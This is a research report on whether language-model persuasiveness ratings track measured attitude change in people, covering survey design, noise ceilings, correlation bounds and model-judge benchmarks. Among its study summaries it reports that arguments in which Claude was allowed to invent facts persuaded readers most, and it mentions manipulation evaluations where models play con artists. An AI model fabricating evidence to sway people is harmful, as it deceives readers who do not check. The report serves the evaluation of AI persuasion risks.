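# Persuasiveness Ratings by Language Models Compared with Measured Attitude Change in People

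## Persuasiveness ratings and attitude change as two measurements

A persuasiveness rating is a score for how persuasive a text seems. Measured attitude change is how much the text changes what people say they believe. Large language models can rate thousands of texts in an afternoon, and researchers and AI companies use these ratings to judge how persuasive arguments or other models are, but measuring attitude change takes an experiment with people. Whether ratings can stand in for measured attitude change depends on how closely the two agree, and few studies have collected both for the same texts.

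A hypothetical example shows how the two measurements can differ. Suppose a language model rates two arguments for charging drivers to enter a city's centre at rush hour. The first, at 300 words, explains how each extra car slows all the others, cites cleaner air in cities that have such a charge, and answers the objection that the charge falls hardest on the poor. The second is two sentences long and says only that the revenue would double the number of buses on routes the readers already use. The model might well give the first an 8 out of ten and the second a 5, because the first is better supported and fairer to the other side. Now suppose two groups of residents each read one of the arguments, and mark their agreement with the charge on a seven-point scale before and after. Average agreement rises from 4.0 to 4.1 in the group that reads the long argument, because most of its members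 had already heard those points, and from 4.0 to 4.5 in the group that reads the short one, because its members hadn't known about the buses. The model's scores may be fair as judgments of quality, but they rank the arguments' effects in the wrong order. Residents might have made the same mistake if asked which argument was stronger. Researchers call such ratings by people "perceived effectiveness".

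### How experimenters measure attitude change

Researchers measure attitude change in two ways. In a before-and-after design, the same person answers the same question twice, and the change is the difference between the answers. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, used this design in its 2024 study of written arguments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used it too. Participants gave their view of one political issue on a three-item scale from 0 to 100, talked with a model or read a message from one, and immediately filled in the same scale again. In a "post-only" design, researchers randomly assign people to a treated group, which sees the message, or a control group, which does not. Everyone answers once, afterwards, and the change is the difference between the two groups' averages.

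Random assignment protects the post-only design from systematic error, but the estimates are still very noisy because people's attitudes differ far more than a message changes them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots that disclose their intent to persuade, and participants' attitudes after the treatment had a standard deviation of 27 points on a 100-point scale. With that spread and 100 readers in each group, the standard error of the difference between the group averages is about 3.8 points. A message that truly moves people by three points would then appear to move them in the opposite direction in about one experiment out of five.

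Asking people beforehand as well as afterward removes much of this noise, since each person serves as their own comparison. But the first question may change the second answer by alerting people to the topic or making them want to look consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, argued that asking beforehand adds precision without this distortion. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated six classic survey experiments with 13,163 American adults and varied the design at random. Asking twice shrank the measured effects by 20% on average but roughly halved the standard errors. That is a good trade in most cases, because the effect becomes about 1.6 times as large relative to its standard error.

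The direction of the distortion is less certain for arguments. McDonald and Hanmer (2025), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, found larger effects when the same people answered repeatedly, and suggest that repeating the question lets people revise their view. They ran only two experiments, but policy arguments are closer to the subject of this report than the question wordings and party cues that make up much of the larger study.

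Participants may also report a change in attitude to please the experimenter. Someone who answers a question, reads an argument for one side and then sees the same question again can easily guess what the researcher hopes to find. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review from experimental economics, concludes that good design normally deals with this problem. *Demand effects in survey experiments* tested for it directly in studies with over 12,000 participants and found that telling people what the experimenter was after did not alter the treatment effects. The problem is even smaller when comparing arguments, because if politeness adds the same tenth of a point to every argument, it raises all the averages without changing their order. It distorts the comparison only if some arguments make the researcher's wishes more obvious than others.

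Having each person read several messages saves money, but the first message may change how the person responds to the second, an effect called carryover. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, consider a design in which half the participants see the treatment first and half see it second. If average carryover differs between the two orders, pooling both rounds gives the true effect plus half of that difference. The usual statistical test for carryover has less power than the test for the effect itself, so failing to detect carryover is weak evidence that there is none.

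In three of their experiments, Jordan and colleagues asked participants whether a message had changed their mind. Among those whose answers had shifted, half reported no change, and another 11% reported a change in the opposite direction. Some of those shifts were probably careless answering, but the result is still evidence against treating people's own reports as an accurate record of whether they were persuaded.

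All of this concerns stated agreement, not what people intend to do or actually do. Some research also counts persuasiveness ratings as measures of attitude. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) gathered 12 estimates comparing models with human persuaders. They classed ten as attitude outcomes, but two of those ten use perceived effectiveness, which they warn may overstate persuasion.

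### Why evaluators want a substitute

Experiments that measure attitude change are expensive because they need many respondents. Clifford and colleagues estimate that detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% probability takes around 1,000 respondents in a post-only design and 200 to 600 in a before-and-after design. An evaluator comparing many arguments or models has to pay for such samples repeatedly, and a model's successor may come out before the study is finished. Even with enough money, a researcher cannot readily let a model try to talk unsuspecting people out of their savings. Regulators want to know about this sort of ability, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most capable models commit to assessing. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye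 of the Evaluation*, therefore had fifteen models play a con artist against another model holding an imaginary $100. An earlier review with the same first author, *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, counted 30 fully automated methods in 27 papers. Researchers have checked only some of these methods against results from people. The results were good for methods that score arguments and more mixed for those that measure a change in belief or behaviour.

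### Four ways to use a model as judge

*Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 150 articles on computational persuasion, treats "AI as Persuasion Judge" as a separate role that includes detecting manipulative rhetoric. Here, a model judge is a language model that an evaluator asks to score, compare or forecast the persuasive effect of a text.

In the simplest method, the evaluator gives the model a text and a rubric, say from 1 for ineffective to 5 for highly effective, and the model returns a score.

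Alternatively, the model chooses between two texts, which removes the need to use a scale consistently. The order of presentation can sway the choice, so careful evaluators show each pair in both orders, as Dementaviciute and colleagues did when their judge compared two written justifications for the same recommendation. A related method is to train a smaller model on many human choices between texts and then use it as a fixed scorer.

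A model can also simulate the reader by rating its support for a claim before and after it reads an argument or takes part in a conversation. These ratings look like measured attitude change, but no person has changed their mind, and the result depends on which model is used. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced their simulated reader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, with a Claude model, the new ranking of persuaders correlated with the old one at 0.77 on one task and 0.83 on another.

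Lastly, the model can predict the rating that a real person will give at the end, based on the message or transcript and often the person's starting view. This is the only one of the four arrangements in which the model estimates what the experiment measures. The other three depend on the assumption that a text that earns a high score, wins a comparison or changes a simulated reader's view will also change a real person's view.

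### Statistics of agreement

Most studies report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the judge's scores and the measured changes follow a straight line. It is 1 when they fall exactly on a rising line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Spearman's correlation compares only their rank order. Neither shows whether the predicted changes are the right size. A judge whose predictions are always ten times too large, such as 30 points when people move by three, still has a correlation of 1.

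Cohen's kappa is for verdicts, such as whether or not a reader changed their view. It takes the share of cases on which two sets of verdicts agree, subtracts the share on which they would agree by chance, and divides by the largest value that this difference could have:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Subtracting chance agreement matters when one verdict is much more common than the others. If nine readers in ten do not change their attitude, a judge that always answers "no change" is right in 90% of cases but has a kappa of 0. The judge in Dementaviciute and colleagues' comparison of justifications agreed with 77% of 211 human verdicts, for a kappa of 0.62, which implies chance agreement of about 39%. Those verdicts were about which justification was more persuasive, so this kappa measures agreement between two sets of ratings and is not evidence about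 attitude change.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is useful when the outcome is yes or no but the judge gives a score. The curve shows, for every possible cut-off, the share of real changes the judge correctly identifies and the share of non-changes it wrongly counts as changes. The AUC is the probability that the judge gave a higher score to a randomly chosen reader who changed their view than to a randomly chosen reader who did not. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

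Any of these figures can mislead a reader who does not know what is being compared. Suppose a study reports how well a model forecasts each person's attitude rating after a conversation. Starting ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the conversation adds shifts with a standard deviation of 10 points, unrelated to the starting ratings. A model that repeats each person's starting rating would have a correlation of 0.93 with the final ratings across people, but a correlation of zero with the shifts.

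A message-level correlation is a harder and more relevant test. It compares each message's rating with the average attitude change among its readers, so stable differences between people largely cancel out.

Other studies compare whole models by averaging results over everything each model wrote. These averages are steadier, but there are few models to compare. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared fifteen and estimated that a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. Model averages also reflect more than the wording of arguments. One automated method in that study produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.90 with the ranking from a test of general capability. In another, a game of tricking a partner into saying a codeword, Claude-Fable-5.1 scored zero because it refused to play. A judge could therefore rank models correctly and still be unable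 to tell which of two arguments by the same model will work better.

### The noise ceiling

An experiment's averages contain noise, so even if a judge's scores matched the true effect of every argument, they would not correlate perfectly with the results. The highest expected correlation for such a judge is called the noise ceiling, and it follows in a few steps from the definition of a correlation.

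Let J be the judge's score for an argument, and A the average attitude change among its readers. Each is the sum of a stable part and noise: J = S + e and A = T + u. Here S is the score that the judge would give on average over endless repetitions, and T is the average change that endless readers would show. If the noise terms are independent of each other and of the stable parts, they contribute nothing to the covariance, so cov(J, A) = cov(S, T). They do add to the variances. Reliability is the share of the variance that is not noise, which makes the judge's reliability r_J = var(S)/var(J) and the outcome's reliability r_A = var(T)/var(A). A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, and substitution gives

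observed correlation = true correlation × √(r_J × r_A)

The psychologist Charles Spearman published this relation in 1904. For a perfect judge, the true correlation and r_J are both 1, so the ceiling is √r_A.

The reliability of the outcome depends on how many people read each argument. If s_b is the standard deviation of the true differences between arguments, s_w that of individual shifts around an argument's average, and n the number of readers per argument, then

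r_A = s_b² / (s_b² + s_w²/n)

Dementaviciute and colleagues used the same formula, with models in place of arguments, to plan how many test items they needed.

Suppose the true differences between arguments have a standard deviation of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and individual shifts have a standard deviation of 1.0 point. With three readers per argument, the reliability of the average shift is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.333), or about 0.11, so the ceiling on its correlation with the ratings is about 0.33.

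| Readers per argument | Reliability of the average change | Highest correlation a perfect judge can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 225 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The meaning of an observed correlation of 0.30 therefore depends on how many people read each argument. With three readers per argument, 0.30 is close to the highest possible result, and dividing it by the ceiling gives a true correlation of about 0.92. With 100 readers, the same 0.30 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.34. According to the table, an experimenter would need 22,500 people to compare 100 arguments at a reliability of 0.90, with a fresh group for each argument.

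The reliability in this formula is easy to confuse with Cronbach's alpha, which papers report more often and which measures how closely the items of a scale are related. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an alpha of .90 before the treatment and .92 after it for its three-item attitude scale. Such values mean that the scale distinguishes people with different views quite well, but they don't show whether it distinguishes one message from another. A study could have an alpha of .92 and a message-level reliability of 0.11.

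The correction also has limits. Researchers estimate s_b from the same noisy data, and when the true differences between arguments are small, the estimate may be badly off, which makes the corrected correlation unstable. The ceiling describes an average over many possible experiments, so the correlation in a study with few arguments can exceed it by chance. A judge can also be highly reliable but wrong, for instance if it always scores longer texts higher.

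A low correlation is more informative when the measures are reliable. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared how eight automated methods ranked models. The methods' reliabilities lay between 0.82 and 0.99, so any two of them could have correlated at 0.86 or more despite noise. The average correlation was 0.25, or 0.29 after correcting for noise. The methods therefore rank models differently, and they cannot all be good predictors of the same change in people.

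## Ratings by people and ratings by models

Public health researchers had to decide how far to trust persuasiveness ratings long before language models could produce them. An agency with thirty draft anti-smoking advertisements can't wait a year to learn which ones make people quit, so its researchers show the drafts to smokers, ask how convincing each one is, and choose those with the highest ratings. This assumes that the highest-rated advertisements also change the most minds.

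### Perceived and actual effectiveness

Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pointed out that researchers had assumed, without demonstrating it, that perceived effectiveness predicts actual effectiveness. They combined 40 results and found an average correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude, after correcting for measurement noise. Ratings therefore account for about 17% of the differences in attitude (0.41 squared). The correlation also seemed to depend on features of the studies, but which features mattered depended on the method of analysis. Dillard and colleagues still considered ratings useful for choosing messages, particularly where actual effects are difficult or impossible to measure.

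Noar and colleagues later looked only at tobacco messages and at studies that followed people over time. In the six they found, people who rated the messages as more effective had stronger intentions to quit afterwards (an average correlation of 0.26) and did more to quit (0.20).

Correlations like these don't show whether people agree with a message because it seemed strong or call it strong because they already agreed. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (2007) reports five studies, each with between 119 and 237 participants, and the results of all five supported the first explanation. However, at least two of them measured everything at a single point in time, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Zhao, Delahanty and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived message effectiveness and campaign-targeted beliefs*, had better data for this question, from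 1,128 participants followed through five waves of surveys about a national campaign against youth smoking. Ratings predicted later beliefs, but beliefs also predicted later ratings, so a rating partly reflects what the reader already thought.

Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, tested in 2018 whether ratings can identify the more effective of two messages, which is what a campaigner choosing between advertisements needs to know. He collected 151 comparisons between two messages for which researchers had both ratings and a measure of actual effect. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of them, which he reported was not significantly different from chance.

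Noise in the experiments probably makes that result look worse than it is. Suppose the experiments put the two messages in the wrong order one time in five, as they would with 100 readers per message and a true difference of three points in the example of the previous section. Even perfect ratings would then match the experiments only 80% of the time, and a 58% match would mean that the ratings pick the better message about 63% of the time. If the experiments were wrong one time in three, the ratings would be picking the better message about 74% of the time. Such error rates are plausible because messages tend to differ so little in their effects. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in message design, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side's case, and found differences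 that were statistically significant but small.

However, the 58% comes from only 151 comparisons, so its margin of error is about eight points even if all of them are independent. O'Keefe also found that, across 35 studies, the average rank correlation between the messages' ratings and their effects was −0.05. This result is harder to explain by noise, because correcting a correlation that close to zero usually leaves it close to zero. Ratings may be somewhat better than a coin toss, but these results give campaigners little reason to rely on them.

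### Why a correlation across people cannot rank messages

Ratings correlate with attitudes and intentions in dozens of studies but still fail to identify the better message. O'Keefe later argued that these results are consistent because they compare different things. The positive correlations compare people, and show that those who rate a message highly also tend to hold the attitude it recommends. A campaigner choosing between messages needs to know whether the message with the higher average rating also has the larger average effect.

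A correlation contains no information about averages. If every reader's attitude rose by ten points, the correlation between their ratings and their attitudes would stay the same. The correlation among an advertisement's readers therefore wouldn't show a difference even if the advertisement moved them all ten points further than a rival does.

Pooling the readers of both advertisements doesn't solve the problem. In the invented example below, four smokers see advertisement A and four others see advertisement B. Each smoker rates the advertisement and then the strength of their intention to quit, both out of ten.

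| Advertisement | Ratings by its four readers | The same readers' intentions to quit | Average rating | Average intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 7, 5, 3 | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 9, 7, 5, 3 | 5 | 6 |

Across all eight smokers, ratings and intentions correlate at 0.90. But advertisement A has the higher average rating and advertisement B has the higher average intention, so a campaigner who followed the ratings would broadcast the wrong one.

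To compute the correlation, a researcher multiplies each smoker's distance from the average rating by their distance from the average intention, then adds up the eight products. The total is 38. Differences among smokers who saw the same advertisement contribute 40, and the difference between the two advertisements contributes −2. The correlation almost entirely reflects differences among people because people differ much more than the advertisements do. A pooled correlation of exactly 1 would mean that the average ratings and average intentions put the messages in the same order, so O'Keefe slightly overstates his point when he says that a correlation across people can never reveal anything about that order. But correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 barely constrain the order of messages with nearly equal effects.

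Some of the studies that researchers had cited in support of ratings could not have tested whether higher-rated messages persuade people more. Davis and colleagues showed every participant the same materials about HIV testing, so there was no second message to compare. Bigsby, Cappella and Seitz showed each participant four of 100 antismoking advertisements and asked about quitting only after they had seen all four, so nobody could tell which one had affected the answer. O'Keefe included his own 2018 article among the works that had confused the two kinds of correlation.

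He also suggested that the correlation across people is positive because a rating may reflect the reader more than the message. A smoker who has already set a date to quit is likely to find an antismoking advertisement convincing, while a committed smoker dismisses it. Six months later the first has quit and the second hasn't, though the advertisement may have had no effect on either. Other results fit this account. People who had received the HPV vaccine rated messages about it more favourably than people who had not, and in several studies smokers who had tried to quit before gave antismoking advertisements higher ratings.

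O'Keefe's argument applies to ratings, not to measured attitudes. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compares effects within 317 studies of 22 message variations and reports that messages' relative effectiveness was strikingly similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Researchers who can't observe behaviour can therefore learn a good deal about which message works better by measuring attitudes, though much less by asking readers to judge the messages.

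### The defence of ratings

Researchers who use ratings have since produced better evidence for them. In *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch either control videos or advertisements from The Real Cost, a campaign to prevent vaping, at three visits over three weeks. The advertisements received higher ratings than the control videos at the first visit, and at a fourth visit the adolescents who had seen the advertisements were less susceptible to vaping than the control group. Each adolescent's ratings at the first visit also predicted their susceptibility at all four visits.

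Ma and colleagues collected two kinds of rating, which Baig (2021) also distinguishes. "Message perceptions" concern whether people are likely to take in a message, and "effects perceptions" concern its potential to change behaviour. In a statistical model of the trial, effects perceptions accounted for the whole effect of the advertisements on susceptibility (standardised estimate −0.30). Message perceptions accounted for only a small part of it (−0.04). The wording of a rating question may therefore matter a great deal.

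*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) cites this trial as evidence against critics such as O'Keefe. The paper found that a warning did not make political advertisements tailored to people's personalities less persuasive, but it measured persuasiveness by ratings on items such as "Overall, I like this ad." If ratings don't track persuasion, the experiment shows only that the warning didn't make people like the advertisements less.

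However, the trial does not really answer O'Keefe's objection. The ratings correctly favored the campaign advertisements over the control videos, but this was the trial's only comparison between sets of messages, and it was an easy one. A campaigner has to choose between advertisements with the same aim, which are far more alike. Ma and colleagues also did not assign the ratings at random, so adolescents with little interest in vaping may have liked the advertisements more. That alone could explain why ratings predicted susceptibility from visit to visit. *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale*, which introduces another set of rating questions, describes the matter as an ongoing debate.

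### How well model judges match human ratings

Much of the research that checks model judges against people also uses people's ratings as the benchmark. The models often agree well with those ratings, but the problem that O'Keefe described still applies, because the ratings may not predict which messages change attitudes.

*Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024) introduces Persuasive-Pairs, a dataset of 2,697 pairs of short texts. One text in each pair came from an existing source, such as a news article, a presidential debate or the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The other was a rewrite by GPT-4, Llama 3 or Mixtral, with instructions to make the text either more or less persuasive. For each pair, three people chose the text with the more persuasive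 language and rated the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy.

The raters' agreement was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Cohen's kappa but allows for more than two raters and treats a near miss as less serious than a complete disagreement. That is good for such a subjective task, though the study's design helped. All the raters had a degree in the arts or humanities, and Pauli and colleagues replaced sets of annotations that failed attention checks or agreed too little with the others, redoing about 16% of all annotations.

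When a model was told to make a text less persuasive, the raters usually agreed that it was. They agreed less often when a model was told to make a text more persuasive, and for the ChangeMyView texts Pauli and colleagues found no agreement between the raters' choices and the instructions. The researchers suspect that the jargon in those texts made the task harder for both the models and the raters. The lack of agreement is a little worrying because the forum's posts are closer than clickbait headlines to real attempts at changing someone's mind.

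Pauli and colleagues used the human choices to train DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than today's chatbots, to predict the raters' average verdict on a scale from −3 to 3. Swapping the two texts should only reverse the sign, so they trained it on every pair in both orders. Dementaviciute and colleagues later used this scorer in one of their nine automated methods, where fifteen models rewrote 230 texts to make them more persuasive. Its ranking of the models had a reliability of 0.99, the highest of the nine. This reliability is not evidence that the higher-scoring rewrites change more minds, because a fixed scorer always gives the same score to the same pair. Pauli and colleagues define persuasive language as a style of writing and state that they do not measure whether the persuasion succeeds.

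In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) tested model judges on longer texts, using 631 debate speeches of about 600 words that IBM had collected to evaluate a debating system. Expert human debaters had given 152 of the speeches, and automated systems had produced the rest, some by combining arguments that people had written. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 for how far they agreed that "This speech is a good opening speech for supporting the topic." Sternlicht and colleagues asked 23 models the same question.

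The researchers first replaced one member of each pair of human raters with a model and recalculated agreement using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Some models agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other, and Qwen-2.5-72B agreed more closely. When the researchers compared the models' rankings of speeches with the average human scores, larger models generally did better, although OpenAI's o3 did worse than its general ability would suggest. Asking the larger models to justify their scores helped slightly.

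The strong judges' correlations with people were highest, between 0.85 and 0.92, when scores were averaged by the source of the speech. But there were only a handful of sources, ranging from GPT-2, a primitive model by current standards, to expert debaters. Recognising that the experts are better is much easier than choosing between two competent speeches. The judges also exaggerated how much better the experts were. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the experts' speeches about 4 on average, as people did, but gave some of the machine-generated ones about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did.

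Sternlicht and colleagues then had the best model judges rate new speeches by GPT-4.1, and the models rated these above the experts' speeches. The models had been chosen as judges for their agreement with human ratings, but those ratings covered no speeches by a model newer than GPT-2. The models' ratings of the new speeches may still be right, but their agreement with people on the older speeches is weak evidence for that, because the new speeches are much more fluent.

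In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) tried to measure persuasiveness through behaviour instead of opinions. Their benchmark, PersuasionBench, uses 1.57 million pairs of tweets, and in most pairs both tweets come from the same company's account. The tweets in a pair have similar content and were posted within 45 days of each other, but one received many more likes. In some tasks, a model predicts which tweet received more likes. In others, it rewrites the less successful tweet. The rewrite has no likes because it was never posted, so a model judge or people evaluate it instead. The people's evaluations again measure perceived effectiveness. Likes are also a doubtful sign of persuasion, because people can like a tweet they already agreed with.

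The work of Dementaviciute and colleagues suggests that researchers can rarely check a model judge even against human ratings. Three of their nine methods used a model judge, but only one of the original studies, a comparison of written justifications, had released its human verdicts. Their judge's kappa with those verdicts was 0.62, while the original study's judge reached only 0.46. The two judges agreed with each other at 0.53, so the choice of judge matters.

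The methods' rankings of models agreed only weakly overall, and their average correlation was zero for the five most advanced models.

*LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation* found that automated methods that score arguments agree with people better than methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour. This may be partly because ratings are easier to predict. The model and the person rate the same text on the same question, and both ratings can reflect common ideas about what a good argument looks like.

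Ratings are also easier to measure reliably than attitude change. If any two people's ratings of a set of speeches have a correlation of 0.3, the average of fifteen people's ratings would have a reliability of 0.87. To measure attitude change that reliably in the previous section's example, where true differences between arguments were small and individual shifts varied widely, an experimenter would need about 170 readers per argument. A judge could therefore agree much more closely with ratings than with attitude change because the ratings contain less noise. But a calculation with three correlations shows that noise is only part of the problem.

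### From agreement with ratings to agreement with change

A judge may predict attitude change poorly even if its scores have a correlation of 0.8 with people's average ratings of the same messages and those ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with measured attitude change.

To see what actually follows, put all three measures in standard units, so that each has a variance of 1. Let H be the average human rating of a message, J the judge's score and C the attitude change. The judge's score and the change can each be split into a part that follows the human rating and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it:

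J = 0.8H + e

C = 0.4H + f

The remainder e has a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and f has a variance of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. The correlation between the judge's score and the change is then

corr(J, C) = 0.8 × 0.4 + cov(e, f) = 0.32 + cov(e, f)

The two known correlations don't determine the last term. It is a covariance, so in magnitude it can be no larger than the product of the two standard deviations, √(0.36 × 0.84), or about 0.55. The judge's correlation with attitude change could therefore be anywhere from −0.23 to 0.87. It is 0.32 only if the part of the judge's ratings that human ratings don't predict is uncorrelated with the part of attitude change that they don't predict.

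The correlation might be higher or lower. A judge might give a higher rating to an argument containing a fact that few readers know, and that fact might move readers even though they don't reward it in their own ratings. The two remainders would then be positively correlated, and the judge's correlation with attitude change would be above 0.32. Or the judge might reward length or polish more than people do. If that quality bores readers or puts them on their guard, the correlation would be lower, and possibly negative.

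The correlation of 0.4 in this example is generous. It is close to the average that Dillard and colleagues found, but their average was largely a correlation across people, and the calculation requires a correlation across messages. O'Keefe found an average of about zero across messages. The table gives the possible range in both cases.

| Judge's correlation with human ratings | Possible correlation with change if ratings correlate with change at 0.4 | Possible correlation with change if ratings do not correlate with change |
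|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.49 to 0.97 | −0.80 to 0.80 |
| 0.80 | −0.23 to 0.87 | −0.60 to 0.60 |
| 0.90 | −0.04 to 0.76 | −0.44 to 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.09 to 0.67 | −0.31 to 0.31 |

Even in the generous case, the judge's correlation with human ratings must exceed about 0.92 to guarantee a positive correlation with attitude change. The extremes are unlikely in practice, since they require a perfect positive or negative correlation between the two remainders. Still, a researcher who has only the first two correlations cannot tell where in the range a judge falls.

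Making the judge agree more closely with people narrows the range of its possible correlations with attitude change, but around a low value. A judge that reproduced the human ratings perfectly would have a correlation of exactly 0.4 with attitude change in the first case and zero in the second, because it would make the same errors. To do better, a judge has to differ from human ratings where those ratings are poor predictors of attitude change, and only an experiment that measures attitude change can show whether it does.

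## Experiments with written arguments

An early reason to doubt model judges came from Anthropic's April 2024 blog post *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which reports how much written arguments changed the opinions of several thousand people. A single paragraph near the end mentions an attempt to run a similar experiment with models as the readers. The models' scores "did not correlate well" with the human results.

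### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic chose 28 topics on which few people hold settled views, such as content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote two opposing claims about each. For each of the 56 claims, three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. Five Claude models also argued for every claim, using four prompts. One called for a compelling case that would win over a sceptic, one for the rhetorical techniques of an expert persuader, and one for logical reasoning. The fourth allowed the model to make up facts, statistics and sources. This produced 1,120 arguments by models and 168 by people.

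Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument in favour of it, and rated their support again. Three people read each argument, and the average change in their ratings was its persuasiveness score. Most of the 3,832 participants must have read only one argument, so carryover from one argument to the next was hardly a concern.

The human arguments changed readers' views most, but their lead over those by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was not statistically significant. A survey, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), puts the best model's effect at around half a point on the seven-point scale. Newer Claude models were more persuasive than older ones of the same class. Hölbling and colleagues also found rough parity between models and people when they pooled estimates from other research. The difference was 0.02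 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), although results varied a lot between studies.

The prompt that allowed the model to invent facts produced the most persuasive arguments overall. Logical reasoning and evidence were more persuasive than rhetorical and emotional language, even when the evidence was false. A model judge that detects a made-up statistic may well give a lower score, even though the argument still persuades readers who don't check.

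As a control, Anthropic had people read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their views barely changed. Careless answers therefore can't explain much of the shift on the policy claims. Politeness still could, because a participant who wants to please the researchers can easily change a rating on space exploration but would feel silly changing one on the freezing point of water. A better control would have been a group that rated the same policy claims twice without reading an argument in between.

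### Why the models' scores might have differed

In Anthropic's automated version, models generated claims and arguments, and the researchers measured how far a model's stated view shifted. They used the model as a simulated reader and did not ask it to predict how people would respond. Anthropic published no correlation coefficient, so "did not correlate well" could describe a correlation of zero or one of 0.4. It also did not publish the prompt, or say how many arguments the comparison covered and whether it compared single arguments or the averages of whole models.

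Anthropic suggests three possible reasons why models' ratings differ from measured attitude change. Models may rate their own arguments above those written by people, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the social reasoning needed to judge persuasion. The post does not test these explanations, but each would produce different evidence.

If models prefer their own arguments, they should rate model-written texts too high relative to the measured attitude change. This bias should shrink when a model from another company does the rating and disappear when the comparison includes only the 168 human arguments.

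A model that agrees too readily would shift by a similar amount whatever it read. Anthropic's topics are suited to testing this because each pairs two opposing claims. People also move towards whichever side they read, so the signs of excessive agreeableness would be unusually uniform shifts, and shifts in response to garbled arguments or arguments disputing the freezing point of water. If agreeableness is the whole problem, asking the same model to choose the stronger of two arguments should solve it, since it can't agree that both are stronger.

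Weak social reasoning is a harder explanation to test. If it causes the errors, they should persist when researchers change the judge and the question, but shrink as models become more capable. A fair test would also ask people to predict the same shifts in attitude. If people did no better, the errors would reflect the difficulty of the task rather than a weakness specific to models. That is quite possible, since people's ratings were poor at identifying the more persuasive of two messages in O'Keefe's comparisons.

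Anthropic does not mention a fourth explanation, which is noise in the human results.

### Three readers per argument

With only three readers per argument, the noise ceiling could be low. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) scored the arguments in the released data strategy by strategy and predicted individual readers' responses with a typical error of 0.82 points. This suggests that individual shifts vary around an argument's average with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points or slightly less. The size of the true differences between arguments is unknown, so the table shows results for four possible values. The last column shows the correlation researchers could expect from a fairly good judge, whose scores correlate at 0.6 with the arguments' true effects.

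| True standard deviation between arguments (points) | Reliability of a three-reader average | Noise ceiling | Expected correlation for a fairly good judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.39 |

A researcher who saw the last figure in any row might reasonably write that the scores did not correlate well. So if Anthropic compared single arguments, its result is weak evidence against the models.

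Noise is a less convincing explanation if Anthropic compared whole models, because each model's average rests on 672 readings (56 claims, four prompts and three readers) and has a standard error of about 0.03 points. But five models and one group of human writers give only six data points, and a correlation across six points has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant. Comparing the twenty combinations of model and prompt, with 168 readings each, would be a better test than either.

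The reliability can be calculated from the released data, which include each reader's ratings. Dividing the average variance among readers of the same argument by three gives the noise variance of the arguments' averages, and the reliability follows from that. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how models represent meaning, used a similar calculation to set a noise ceiling for human ratings. It would have needed between 14 and 29 raters per item to reach a reliability of 0.90. To reach the same reliability, Anthropic's arguments would need 64 readers each if the true standard deviation between them is 0.3 points, and 144 if it is 0.2.

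### Scoring the released arguments

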